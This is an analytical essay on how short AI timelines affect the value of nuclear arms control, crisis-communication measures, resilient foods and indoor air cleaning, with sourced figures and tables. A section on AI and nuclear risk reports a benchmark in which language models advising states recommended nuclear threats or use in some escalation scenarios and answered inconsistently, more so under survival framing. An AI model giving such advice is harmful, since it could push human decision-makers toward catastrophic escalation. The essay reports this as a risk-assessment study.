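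A short timeline also makes durability less important. Suppose that a quick withdrawal takes nine months and then has a 10 per cent chance of reversal every year, while a treaty takes ten years but is permanent. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is five years away, the withdrawal gives an expected 3.8 years of smaller deployed forces before it arrives, and the treaty gives 1.8. If the median is 12 years away, the treaty does better, with 9.7 years against 6.1. The lack of binding terms in 1991 was a serious weakness for anyone planning for the mid-21st century, but it would matter less to someone who expects transformative AI around 2031.

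Unusual conditions made both reductions possible. In August 1991 hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that Bush and his advisers had concluded that the Soviet Union was too troubled to be an immediate threat. But they worried about thousands of short-range weapons in republics that were trying to break away. Both armies had many weapons they no longer needed, and Moscow badly wanted to save money. South Africa faced less danger after Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. It also had no nuclear-armed rival whose agreement it needed.

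A president can still withdraw weapons by order. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, studied the 1991 initiatives alongside two other unilateral steps and argues that such moves are quick and flexible and could help restart stalled talks. Most of the other conditions behind the earlier cuts no longer exist. Russia already keeps its tactical warheads in central storage, and the United States has only about 100 deployed, all in Europe. A repeat of 1991 would therefore have to cover strategic weapons, which both governments are spending heavily to replace. Neither government considers the other too weak to be a threat, and no nuclear-armed state shows any sign of giving up its arsenal as South Africa did.

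### The position in December 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year while Russia and the United States negotiated. Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), though Russia says the United States never replied. Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake agreement to respect the limits for six months, but American officials denied that any informal agreement existed.

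Both countries may be respecting the limits anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russian officials promised to do so for as long as the United States did. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. But an increase in warheads would be hard to detect without inspections. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors could check under New START.

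On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks were overdue and predicted "a process that takes a long time", because experts would have to work through every detail. Trump had just used Xi Jinping's state visit to argue for three-way talks with Russia and China, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. When the United States calls for including China, Russia asks to include Britain and France as well.

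Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) confirms that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no talks on cutting arsenals. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same vow in 1985. The three countries have also held formal discussions on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but the Arms Control Association sees no tangible results from them on disarmament.

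Still, the vow of 1985 came two years before the INF Treaty, so a vague statement can come early in a process that ends in real cuts. But Reagan and Gorbachev already had negotiators in Geneva. As of December 2026, the United States is not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China. If talks began in January 2027 and moved as quickly as those for New START, a treaty could take effect near the end of 2028, and its cuts might be complete in late 2035.

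### Fewer deaths, and perhaps a different chance of war

Smaller arsenals would probably mean fewer deaths in an all-out war, but deaths might fall by a much smaller proportion than warheads, because a commander with fewer warheads would drop the least important targets first. When Bush announced the 1991 withdrawals, a Trident submarine could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour of launch, according to the Los Angeles Times. Removing the first few hundred warheads might save few lives if they were aimed at missile silos in thinly populated areas, and many if they were aimed at ports and factories.

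People disagree more about how cuts change the chance of war. Supporters argue that having fewer weapons on alert reduces the opportunities for accidents, and that inspections and regular data exchanges stop each side from assuming the worst. Sceptics argue that the fear of enormous destruction has kept nuclear powers from fighting one another, and that a small force could be a more tempting target for a surprise attack because the attacker would have fewer weapons to find.

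The effect of reducing arsenals depends largely on which weapons are removed. A silo missile with ten warheads is an attractive target because one or two incoming warheads could destroy all ten, so removing it may make both sides safer. Removing submarines that an enemy can't find might make them less safe. A campaign that asks only for lower totals doesn't specify which weapons should be removed.

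### What an estimate of lobbying leaves out

A researcher estimated on the Effective Altruism Forum that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals would do about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as donating to one of GiveWell's top charities. The researcher had spent a week on the estimate and expressed low confidence in it. The lobbying would aim to persuade the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than about 350 warheads each, roughly what China had at the time.

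The estimate starts from a 0.6 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and an average of 3.2 billion deaths if one happens, nearly all from famine. A $17.6 million campaign would have a 1.5 per cent chance of success. Success would remove 48 per cent of the expected harm, assuming harm rises in proportion to the number of weapons. The benefits would equal 52 years of protection at today's level of danger, a figure that mainly reflects a 2 per cent chance each year that the agreement breaks down.

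These inputs give a figure nearer to 2,500 than 5,000, perhaps because the researcher combined two cost estimates differently. This discrepancy matters much less than the uncertainty about the 1.5 per cent. The researcher had two estimates of the chance of success. One, 17 per cent, was based on past agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but governments had started those efforts themselves, at times when they were likely to work. The other, 0.0000021 per cent, came from multiplying the chances of persuading each of the three countries. The researcher gave the lower estimate about ten times as much weight, but an ordinary weighted average of the two still comes almost entirely from the higher one.

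One reader objected that a geometric mean is better suited to numbers that differ by so many powers of ten. It averages their logarithms, so a very small number can lower the result as strongly as a large one can raise it. With the same ten-to-one weighting, lobbying would then do about 3 per cent as much good per dollar as the GiveWell charity. Another reader pointed to a forecast that implied a yearly chance of war of about 0.27 per cent, which would halve that figure.

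The reader who suggested the geometric mean also thought lobbying was more promising than the multiplication implied, because the three governments' decisions may be linked and a cut by one country alone would do some good. The researcher eventually set the project aside, doubting that such lobbying could work and suspecting that a fuller study might lower the estimate by a factor of about a hundred.

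The estimate does not account for AI or for the time a reduction takes. If the benefit shrinks by 1.9 per cent a year, it adds up to the same total of 52 years. Weighting each year by the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, with a median arrival in five years, lowers that total to 6.3 years if the cuts happen at once and 1.6 years if they take ten years. The next table shows how this affects the comparison with GiveWell's charity, assuming the charity's benefits arrive too soon to lose much value.

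| Chance that lobbying succeeds | No allowance for AI or delay | Median 12 years, ten-year delay | Median 5 years, ten-year delay | Median 2 years, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the original estimate) | 5,000 times | 700 times | 150 times | 8 times |
| 0.006% (geometric mean, equal weights) | 21 times | 3 times | 0.6 times | 0.03 times |
| 0.000009% (geometric mean, ten-to-one weights) | 0.03 times | 0.004 times | 0.001 times | 0.00005 times |

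Assuming a five-year median and a ten-year delay divides the estimate by about 30, while moving from the top row to the bottom row divides it by about 170,000. A funder who believes the original 1.5 per cent should keep lobbying even with a two-year median. A funder who accepts the bottom row should not lobby, even if AI timelines are long. AI timelines change the decision only for funders whose estimates fall between these two, and most funders would benefit more from better evidence on whether outsiders can influence arms control than from a better forecast of AI.

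The estimate also assumes that cuts leave the chance of nuclear war unchanged. If cuts raised that chance from 0.6 to about 1.2 per cent a year, the extra wars would cancel the benefit. A lower chance of war would increase the benefit.

### A freeze before cuts

AI might make limits on nuclear arsenals more valuable and harder to negotiate at the same time. If one power feared that another was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, inspections and data exchanges could at least rule out a secret nuclear build-up alongside it. But a country that expected AI to help its enemies find its hidden missiles might want more warheads as insurance, and so be less willing to accept limits.

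The danger that could arise soonest is that the United States and Russia will return stored warheads to their missiles. Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in reserve. If its missiles and bombers had room for all of them, loading them would increase its deployed strategic warheads by 45 per cent. This would take far less time than building new weapons. The two countries could promise not to do it just as quickly, because the promise would require no dismantlement and, if their leaders made it as a political commitment, no ratification.

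The Arms Control Association proposes such a freeze for all five countries that took part in the earlier dialogue. Each would keep its nuclear forces at their present size and promise not to add warheads to its existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia resumed negotiations on a successor to New START. China would have the least reason to agree, since a freeze would leave it with 620 warheads while its two rivals had several thousand each. The United States and Russia could start without China, and if they are still within New START's limits, they would not have to remove anything.

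Lewis and Stein doubt that an informal promise would mean much. They argue that without agreed definitions or inspections, each side could do more or less as it liked. A treaty that restored the old limits and inspections would answer this objection, and needn't take as long as one that required deep cuts. At the pace of New START, it would be in force within 22 months. That gives it a 78 per cent chance of being in time if the median AI timeline is five years, and a 54 per cent chance if it is two. Peskov's warning suggests that this pace is optimistic. New START's negotiators began while the previous treaty was still in force and only had to satisfy two governments.

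Deep cuts remain a reasonable aim for anyone who gives substantial weight to AI arriving late. On Ord's median of 12 years, a reduction as slow as the INF Treaty would still have about an even chance of being finished before AI arrives. The cuts of 1987 to 1992 also came quickly once political changes that few people had predicted made them possible. A foundation could pay a handful of experts to keep draft limits and inspection plans up to date, which would cost little and be useful immediately if relations suddenly improved. If its median is five years or less, it has much less reason to pay for a twenty-year public campaign for disarmament.

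## Lowering the near-term chance of nuclear war and preparing to survive one

The forum commenter's faster alternatives to disarmament are meant to make nuclear war less likely or less deadly while leaving the weapons in place. Some such measures have taken effect within weeks, but others took years to negotiate, and at least one never started working.

### Hotlines, launch notices and alert levels

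During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two governments opened a teleprinter line on 30 August 1963. Their leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

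Launch notices reduce the chance that one side mistakes a missile test for an attack. Ronald Reagan proposed them in June 1982, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't sign an agreement until May 1988. The notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, and officers alerted Boris Yeltsin to a possible attack. Three years later, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share early-warning data. In 2000, their governments signed a plan for a joint centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

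Leaders can change alert levels fastest, because they need only give an order, as Bush did when he took American bombers off alert in 1991. But changes made this quickly may also be easy to reverse. In January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. An American missile launched by accident would then probably have landed in the ocean, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

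Deeper changes, such as storing warheads away from missiles, would give leaders hours or days to discover that an alarm was false. Opponents fear that in a crisis both sides would rush to put the warheads back, and that whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. Whether to make these changes depends partly on whether false alarms or such races are the greater danger, and AI could affect both.

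Statements about human control of nuclear weapons can also take years. In January 2021, a US government commission recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only people can authorise the weapons' use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The American and Chinese presidents made a similar statement in November 2024.

| Measure | From proposal to effect | In time, median 12 years | In time, median 5 years | In time, median 2 years |
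|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers off alert, 1991 | About 3 weeks | Over 99% | 99% | 98% |
| US–Soviet hotline | 8½ months | 96% | 91% | 78% |
| US–China statement on human control | 3 years 10 months | 80% | 59% | 26% |
| US–Soviet launch notices | Nearly 6 years | 71% | 44% | 13% |

The percentages again assume a constant hazard rate. None of these measures was technically difficult. The slow ones needed another government's consent. The hotline did too, but it was set up quickly because both governments had just been badly frightened.

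### How AI could make a nuclear war more likely

In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI system that compared many sources might have caught the mistake sooner, or it might have hidden the mistake by merging weak evidence into one confident warning. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, fears such systems will create "false confidence" among leaders. The risk is practical because the Pentagon's strategy for AI-supported command systems includes connecting them to nuclear command and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms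 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

AI could also help one country find another's mobile launchers or submarines, which it could then hope to destroy before they were used. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that every nuclear power would then have to assume that its own forces were less safe. A government that feared this might disperse its weapons earlier in a crisis, or plan to launch them on warning of an attack. It could do so even if its rival's AI did not work well, because it couldn't test that system.

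Officers may also ask language models for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying the wording and the country that the model advised. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

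The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their average answers. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, both of which would be common in a real crisis.

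These figures don't predict what a military system would do, because the models had to pick from a short list of options, several have since been replaced by newer models, and Jensen and colleagues didn't define correct answers. But other studies they review point to similar risks. In Payne's crisis simulations, nuclear threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions.

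An AI arms race could also shorten the time for decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a weaker state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent. The paper also acknowledges that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, but says that AI tools for warning and communication could offset or even reverse this effect if governments deployed them in time.

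None of these studies measures how much AI has changed the yearly chance of nuclear war. They give reasons to expect a rise, but the threefold increase used earlier to calculate the value of delayed work is only illustrative.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The meeting followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

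The Lima sentence is narrower than American policy. In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated that a person would stay "in the loop" both for informing the president's decision and for carrying it out. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's mistaken warning would have complied with it.

All the nuclear-armed states but Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have made some promise of human control. But the promises differ, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by their terms. The Pentagon says a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only intervene to stop it. Russia objects to "meaningful human control" because international law doesn't define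 it. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle.

The next agreement concerned accidents and other dangerous events involving AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The two are almost identical, but the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident, gives an opening date or identifies who would answer a call.

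Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the first round of the new dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. That could cause trouble. An earlier AI meeting, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted looser export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

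In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow agenda. Officials would agree on definitions and on procedures for reporting and reviewing incidents. They model these meetings on a maritime safety agreement between the two countries' militaries. Even that agreement has been fragile. China suspended its meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and didn't resume them until April 2024.

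The US and China have also been slow to improve military communication. In November 2025, Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025) reported that the two countries had agreed to create channels. The following July, a Pentagon official told an audience at the Chinese embassy that the two sides were repairing a "once broken" channel, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still listed a memorandum on crisis communication as something to conclude "as soon as possible".

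The broadest commitment is the least well documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent also spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover far more. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without limiting this to weapons.

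| Date | Commitment | Who has put it in writing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate documents |
| September 2026 | A future memorandum on military crisis communication | China's list of outcomes, as a promise to conclude one |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Neither government's published account cited here; the claim rests on Bessent's interview |

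Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the November agreement would work. Such a promise is also very hard to check, because an inspector can count missile silos but can't easily see what software an officer consults.

Each government could do more on its own. It could require that any warning produced with AI include the original sensor data, and that a separate system confirm an attack before anyone recommends a launch. It could also test its advisory models for the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, and bar nuclear staff from using any that fail. An order could start these measures within months without a rival's consent, but the rival might not adopt them.

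### How soot could ruin harvests

If prevention fails, most of the deaths might come from hunger. Nuclear explosions could start fires large enough to merge into firestorms, which carry soot high into the air. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and frosts would shorten growing seasons in countries far from the war.

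Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from a nuclear war would affect food production in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their smallest case, a war between India and Pakistan put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and world calorie production fell by an average of about 7 per cent over the next five years. In the largest, a war between the United States and Russia released 150 million tonnes, and production fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after the larger war if countries stopped trading food and adapted only in limited ways.

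Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear war in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate changed little. Alan Robock and other proponents of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulation had used a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped too early. Reisner's team defended its result. In 2020, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the soot stayed low if a city contained little fuel per square metre but reached the stratosphere if it contained a lot.

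Evidence from real fires is mixed. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, contrary to some predictions, but smoke from Canadian forest fires rose into the stratosphere in 2017 as the sun warmed it. Nobody has observed a hundred modern cities burning at once. The number of cities that would burn is also uncertain, and a war fought mainly against missile silos would produce much less soot than one against cities.

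Planners can prepare without resolving the dispute, because even a 7 per cent fall in food production could cause famine if exporters closed their borders, and a large volcanic eruption could do similar damage. But if the Los Alamos result is right, food preparations would probably save far fewer lives after a nuclear war.

### Feeding people with less sunlight

*Resilient foods* are foods that people could still produce in quantity after such a catastrophe. The non-profit organisation ALLFED works mainly on developing them. The quickest step is to free up existing crops for people to eat. *Resilient food*, a topic page on the effective altruism forum, includes policies for stopping the use of crops for biofuel and most animal farming in an emergency.

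Seaweed is one of the more promising new food sources because it grows quickly and tolerates dim light. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that tropical seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Because seaweed contains so much iodine, people could safely get only about 15 per cent of their diet from it, and the rest of the harvest would have to be used as animal feed or fuel. Factories could also turn plant fibre into sugar or feed natural gas to edible, protein-rich bacteria.

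| Source | Rough time after the catastrophe | Main obstacles | What two to five years of preparation could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops now used for feed and biofuel | Weeks to months | Farmers' losses, transport, export bans | Draft emergency laws and compensation rules |
| Seaweed | 9–14 months for very large output | Seed stock, rope, trained crews | Nurseries and trial farms in several tropical countries |
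| Greenhouse crops | About six months to a first harvest; longer at scale | Plastic film, heating, suitable seed | Tested low-cost designs and lists of suppliers |
| Sugar from plant fibre | About five months for the first converted paper mills | Enzymes, equipment, engineers | Plans for each mill and one full trial conversion |
| Protein from natural gas | A year to meet about a tenth of protein needs | Specialised fermentation plants | Standard factory designs and trained operators |

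The times for sugar and gas protein come from engineering studies linked to ALLFED, which assume that builders work around the clock. The time for greenhouses is a rough estimate of how long it takes to build them and grow one crop. All three times depend on electricity, shipping and some international cooperation surviving, which a war could easily prevent.

AI timelines matter much less for the times in the second column than for the preparation. A nuclear war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would probably delay transformative AI, so hunger, rather than AI, would set the deadline for a seaweed farm started after the war. The world's cereal stocks normally equal around 30 per cent of a year's use, or less than four months' supply. They would last longer if people ate the grain that now goes to animals, but rationing would still have to begin long before the first large seaweed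 harvest.

The preparation has to be finished before both the war and transformative AI. If the median date for transformative AI is five years away, a plan that is ready in year 2 and kept up to date covers an expected 5.5 years, compared with 3.6 years for one that is ready in year 5.

Governments may take longer than the researchers. In June 2022, two US senators introduced a bill requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. It became law that December, and the research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024, 28 months after the bill was introduced. That is quick for a legislature, but before the government could feed people in a catastrophe, officials would still have to decide who could order farmers to slaughter their animals and how to pay them, and then rehearse the plan. A charity could fund a pilot farm sooner, but it couldn't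 requisition grain.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared spending on these foods with spending on AI safety. They measured benefits to the long-term future, mainly from avoiding a collapse from which civilisation might never recover. They ran their models many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. When the inputs came partly from a survey of researchers, resilient foods were the better use of the next dollar in about 98 per cent of runs, and of the hundred-millionth dollar in about 84 per cent.

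Those percentages are the chance that food work is better. They don't show how much better it is, or that it deserves the larger budget. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion study by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, reports 50 to 88 per cent confidence that the first $40 million or so spent preparing for catastrophes that disable electricity and industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety work. It still concludes that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

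An earlier version of the food comparison, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, looked only about 20 years ahead because, its creator explained, nuclear war would be a threat for fewer years if AI came soon. But a 20-year window still includes many years that a short timeline would remove. Suppose a food plan is ready in year 2, leaving 18 years in the window. If the median time to transformative AI is 12 years, about 10 of those 18 years are expected to come before it. The expected number falls to 5 with a median of five years and to 1.4 with a median of two.

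Under the cut-off assumption, and with a steady yearly risk of war, a five-year median therefore divides the benefit by 3.6 and a two-year median by more than 12. If AI tripled the risk throughout, the benefit would recover to 84 per cent of its original size with the five-year median, but only 24 per cent with the two-year median. The published confidence levels can't be adjusted this simply, because the change depends on how often food work came out only narrowly ahead. A shorter timeline could also raise the value of AI safety spending, because the danger is closer, or lower it, because the field can't train enough people to use the money in time.

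Preventing a collapse may also matter because survivors would have another chance to develop AI safely, and a devastated world might build it with worse values. A participant in the forum discussion accepted this but pointed out that if much of the benefit of surviving a nuclear war comes from reaching safe AI later, a donor should ask whether the same money would do more if spent directly on making AI safe.

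The inputs are also weak. Survey answers about whether civilisation would recover from a catastrophe that has never happened are guesses, even when a computer samples them many times. The 2018 model took its estimate of AI safety's value from an even earlier model, which could not reflect today's systems or spending. Denkenberger also co-founded ALLFED, so outside scrutiny is particularly useful. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had the 2022 study evaluated. Taylor (2023) summarised the results in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, and Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*.

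The drop from 98 to 84 per cent reflects diminishing returns, which suit a funder with short timelines. The first few million dollars could pay for draft emergency laws, a seaweed nursery and a trial at one paper mill, all within about two years. Later money would increasingly go to larger pilots and stores of equipment, which take longer and depend more on governments.

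## Germicidal ultraviolet light and cleaner indoor air

The forum commenter thought people might also drop work on clean indoor air, the other slow programme. Wide coverage could take decades, as disarmament can, but a lamp or filter starts cleaning the air as soon as someone switches it on. The case for continuing therefore depends on how much the early installations achieve on their own.

### How lamps and filters clean a room

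People with flu, measles or COVID-19 breathe out germs in particles small enough to float around a room for hours. Ventilation replaces some of the room's air with fresh air. Filters trap the particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the germs' genetic material so they can't multiply.

Traditional germicidal lamps emit light near 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and inflame eyes. Installers therefore mount them high and aim them across the top of the room, where air currents carry germs into the beam. *Far-UVC* lamps emit light near 222 nanometres. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of this light, so the lamps can shine on people.

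Central systems filter air as it passes through a building's ducts. Kaufman, in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, notes that a MERV-13 filter, usually the densest that a central blower can handle, removes at least half of the particles on each pass. But Kaufman guesses that only about a tenth of the world's indoor space has ducts, which are rare in Europe and Asia. Portable units work in any room with a socket, and many contain high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which catch nearly all the particles in the air that passes through them.

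Engineers compare all these methods in *equivalent air changes per hour*. One equivalent air change per hour removes germs at the same rate as supplying one roomful of clean air every hour. For a filter, the figure is the volume of clean air it delivers each hour divided by the volume of the room. For a lamp, it depends on the strength of the light and how vulnerable the germ is. The figures for different methods add up. If an infected person breathes out G germs an hour into a well-mixed room of volume V, the concentration settles at

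C = G / (V × N)

where N is the total number of air changes per hour.

In a room of 30 square metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling and two air changes an hour from ventilation, a portable filter that delivers 160 cubic metres of clean air an hour adds another 2.1 air changes an hour. In Kaufman's computer model, a $500 far-UVC lamp in the same room adds the equivalent of 11.6 air changes an hour when new, and an average of 9.8 over its life as it dims. The last column below assumes that a visitor would have a 50 per cent chance of infection with ventilation alone, and that the chance of escaping infection falls exponentially with the number of germs inhaled.

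| Equipment | Total air changes per hour | Airborne germs, compared with ventilation alone | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 2.0 | 100% | 50% |
| Ventilation and filter | 4.1 | 48% | 28% |
| Ventilation and lamp | 11.8 | 17% | 11% |
| All three | 13.9 | 14% | 9% |

Adding the filter removes half of the germs in a room with only ventilation but achieves little in a room that already has a lamp, so a school with one of each should usually put them in different rooms.

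The lamp's figure is much less certain than the filter's. It is the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, whose individual figures ranged from 0.4 to 44 air changes an hour for a new lamp. Nobody knows where an engineered virus would fall in that range. Neither device does much about germs that pass directly between people talking face to face.

### From test chambers to care homes

Laboratory results for far-UVC are excellent. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, where lamps running within exposure limits cut airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. Those two figures are consistent if ventilation already provided about three air changes an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five for workplaces.

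Upper-room lamps have also prevented infections outside the laboratory. In a study published in 2009, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs on the hospital roof. About 35 per cent of the animals caught tuberculosis when they breathed untreated air, but fewer than 10 per cent did when the ward's lamps were on. Because the guinea pigs were exposed only to piped air, the study did not measure infection at close range, which can also occur between patients and nurses.

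Trials in care homes have been much less encouraging. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 179 conventional ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian homes. The researchers switched the units on in one half of each home for six weeks at a time, swapping halves after a two-week break. Over 110 weeks, residents had 227 infections with the units on and 248 with them off, a difference that could easily be chance. A second analysis found a clearer 12 per cent fall in weekly infections, but the team added it after the trial had run longer than planned. Bedrooms had no units, so residents could still infect visitors and staff there, or be infected by them.

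*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in 91 English care homes. Half the homes received up to five portable filters for shared rooms and up to 16 for bedrooms. Their residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. Hay's team concluded that care homes had no good reason to buy the filters.

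Critics replied that the filters were too weak. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, who both study air quality, separately calculated that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour. Allen also suspected that staff had often left them off, since the trial counted a filter as properly used if it was on at a fifth of checks. This second objection is weaker, because the typical filter was in use on about 97 per cent of days, although staff reported that figure themselves. The trial had used low settings because residents disliked noise and draughts, and Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted anything stronger. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* acknowledges that nobody measured the air. The filters may therefore have failed to clean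 it, or they may have cleaned it while infections spread by touch.

*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive care-home result, but also the least reliable. The study compared ten ordinary Danish care homes with one that had far-UVC lamps in its shared rooms and another that also had them in bedrooms. The researchers did not choose the homes at random, and one member of the team works for the lamps' manufacturer. The home with fewer lamps did far better than the home with more, which suggests that something else explained much of the difference, such as cleaning. The home with fewer lamps cleaned its shared rooms every day, while the other cleaned them once a week.

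| Trial | Infections compared with usual care | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: ultraviolet units in shared areas | 9% fewer | 23% fewer to 9% more |
| England: filters in shared rooms and bedrooms | 8% fewer | 36% fewer to 33% more |
| Denmark: far-UVC in shared rooms | 88% fewer treated in hospital | 66% to 96% fewer |
| Denmark: far-UVC in shared rooms and bedrooms | 31% fewer treated in hospital | 77% fewer to 107% more |

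Results from schools are similar. CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms* reports that filters in 200 American classrooms slightly reduced the variety of viruses but not pupils' exposure to them.

The two randomised care-home trials tested for a 50 per cent reduction and rule it out for the equipment they used, but they don't rule out a reduction of 10 or 20 per cent. Neither trial shows what would happen if every room in a building had the five air changes an hour that the CDC recommends.

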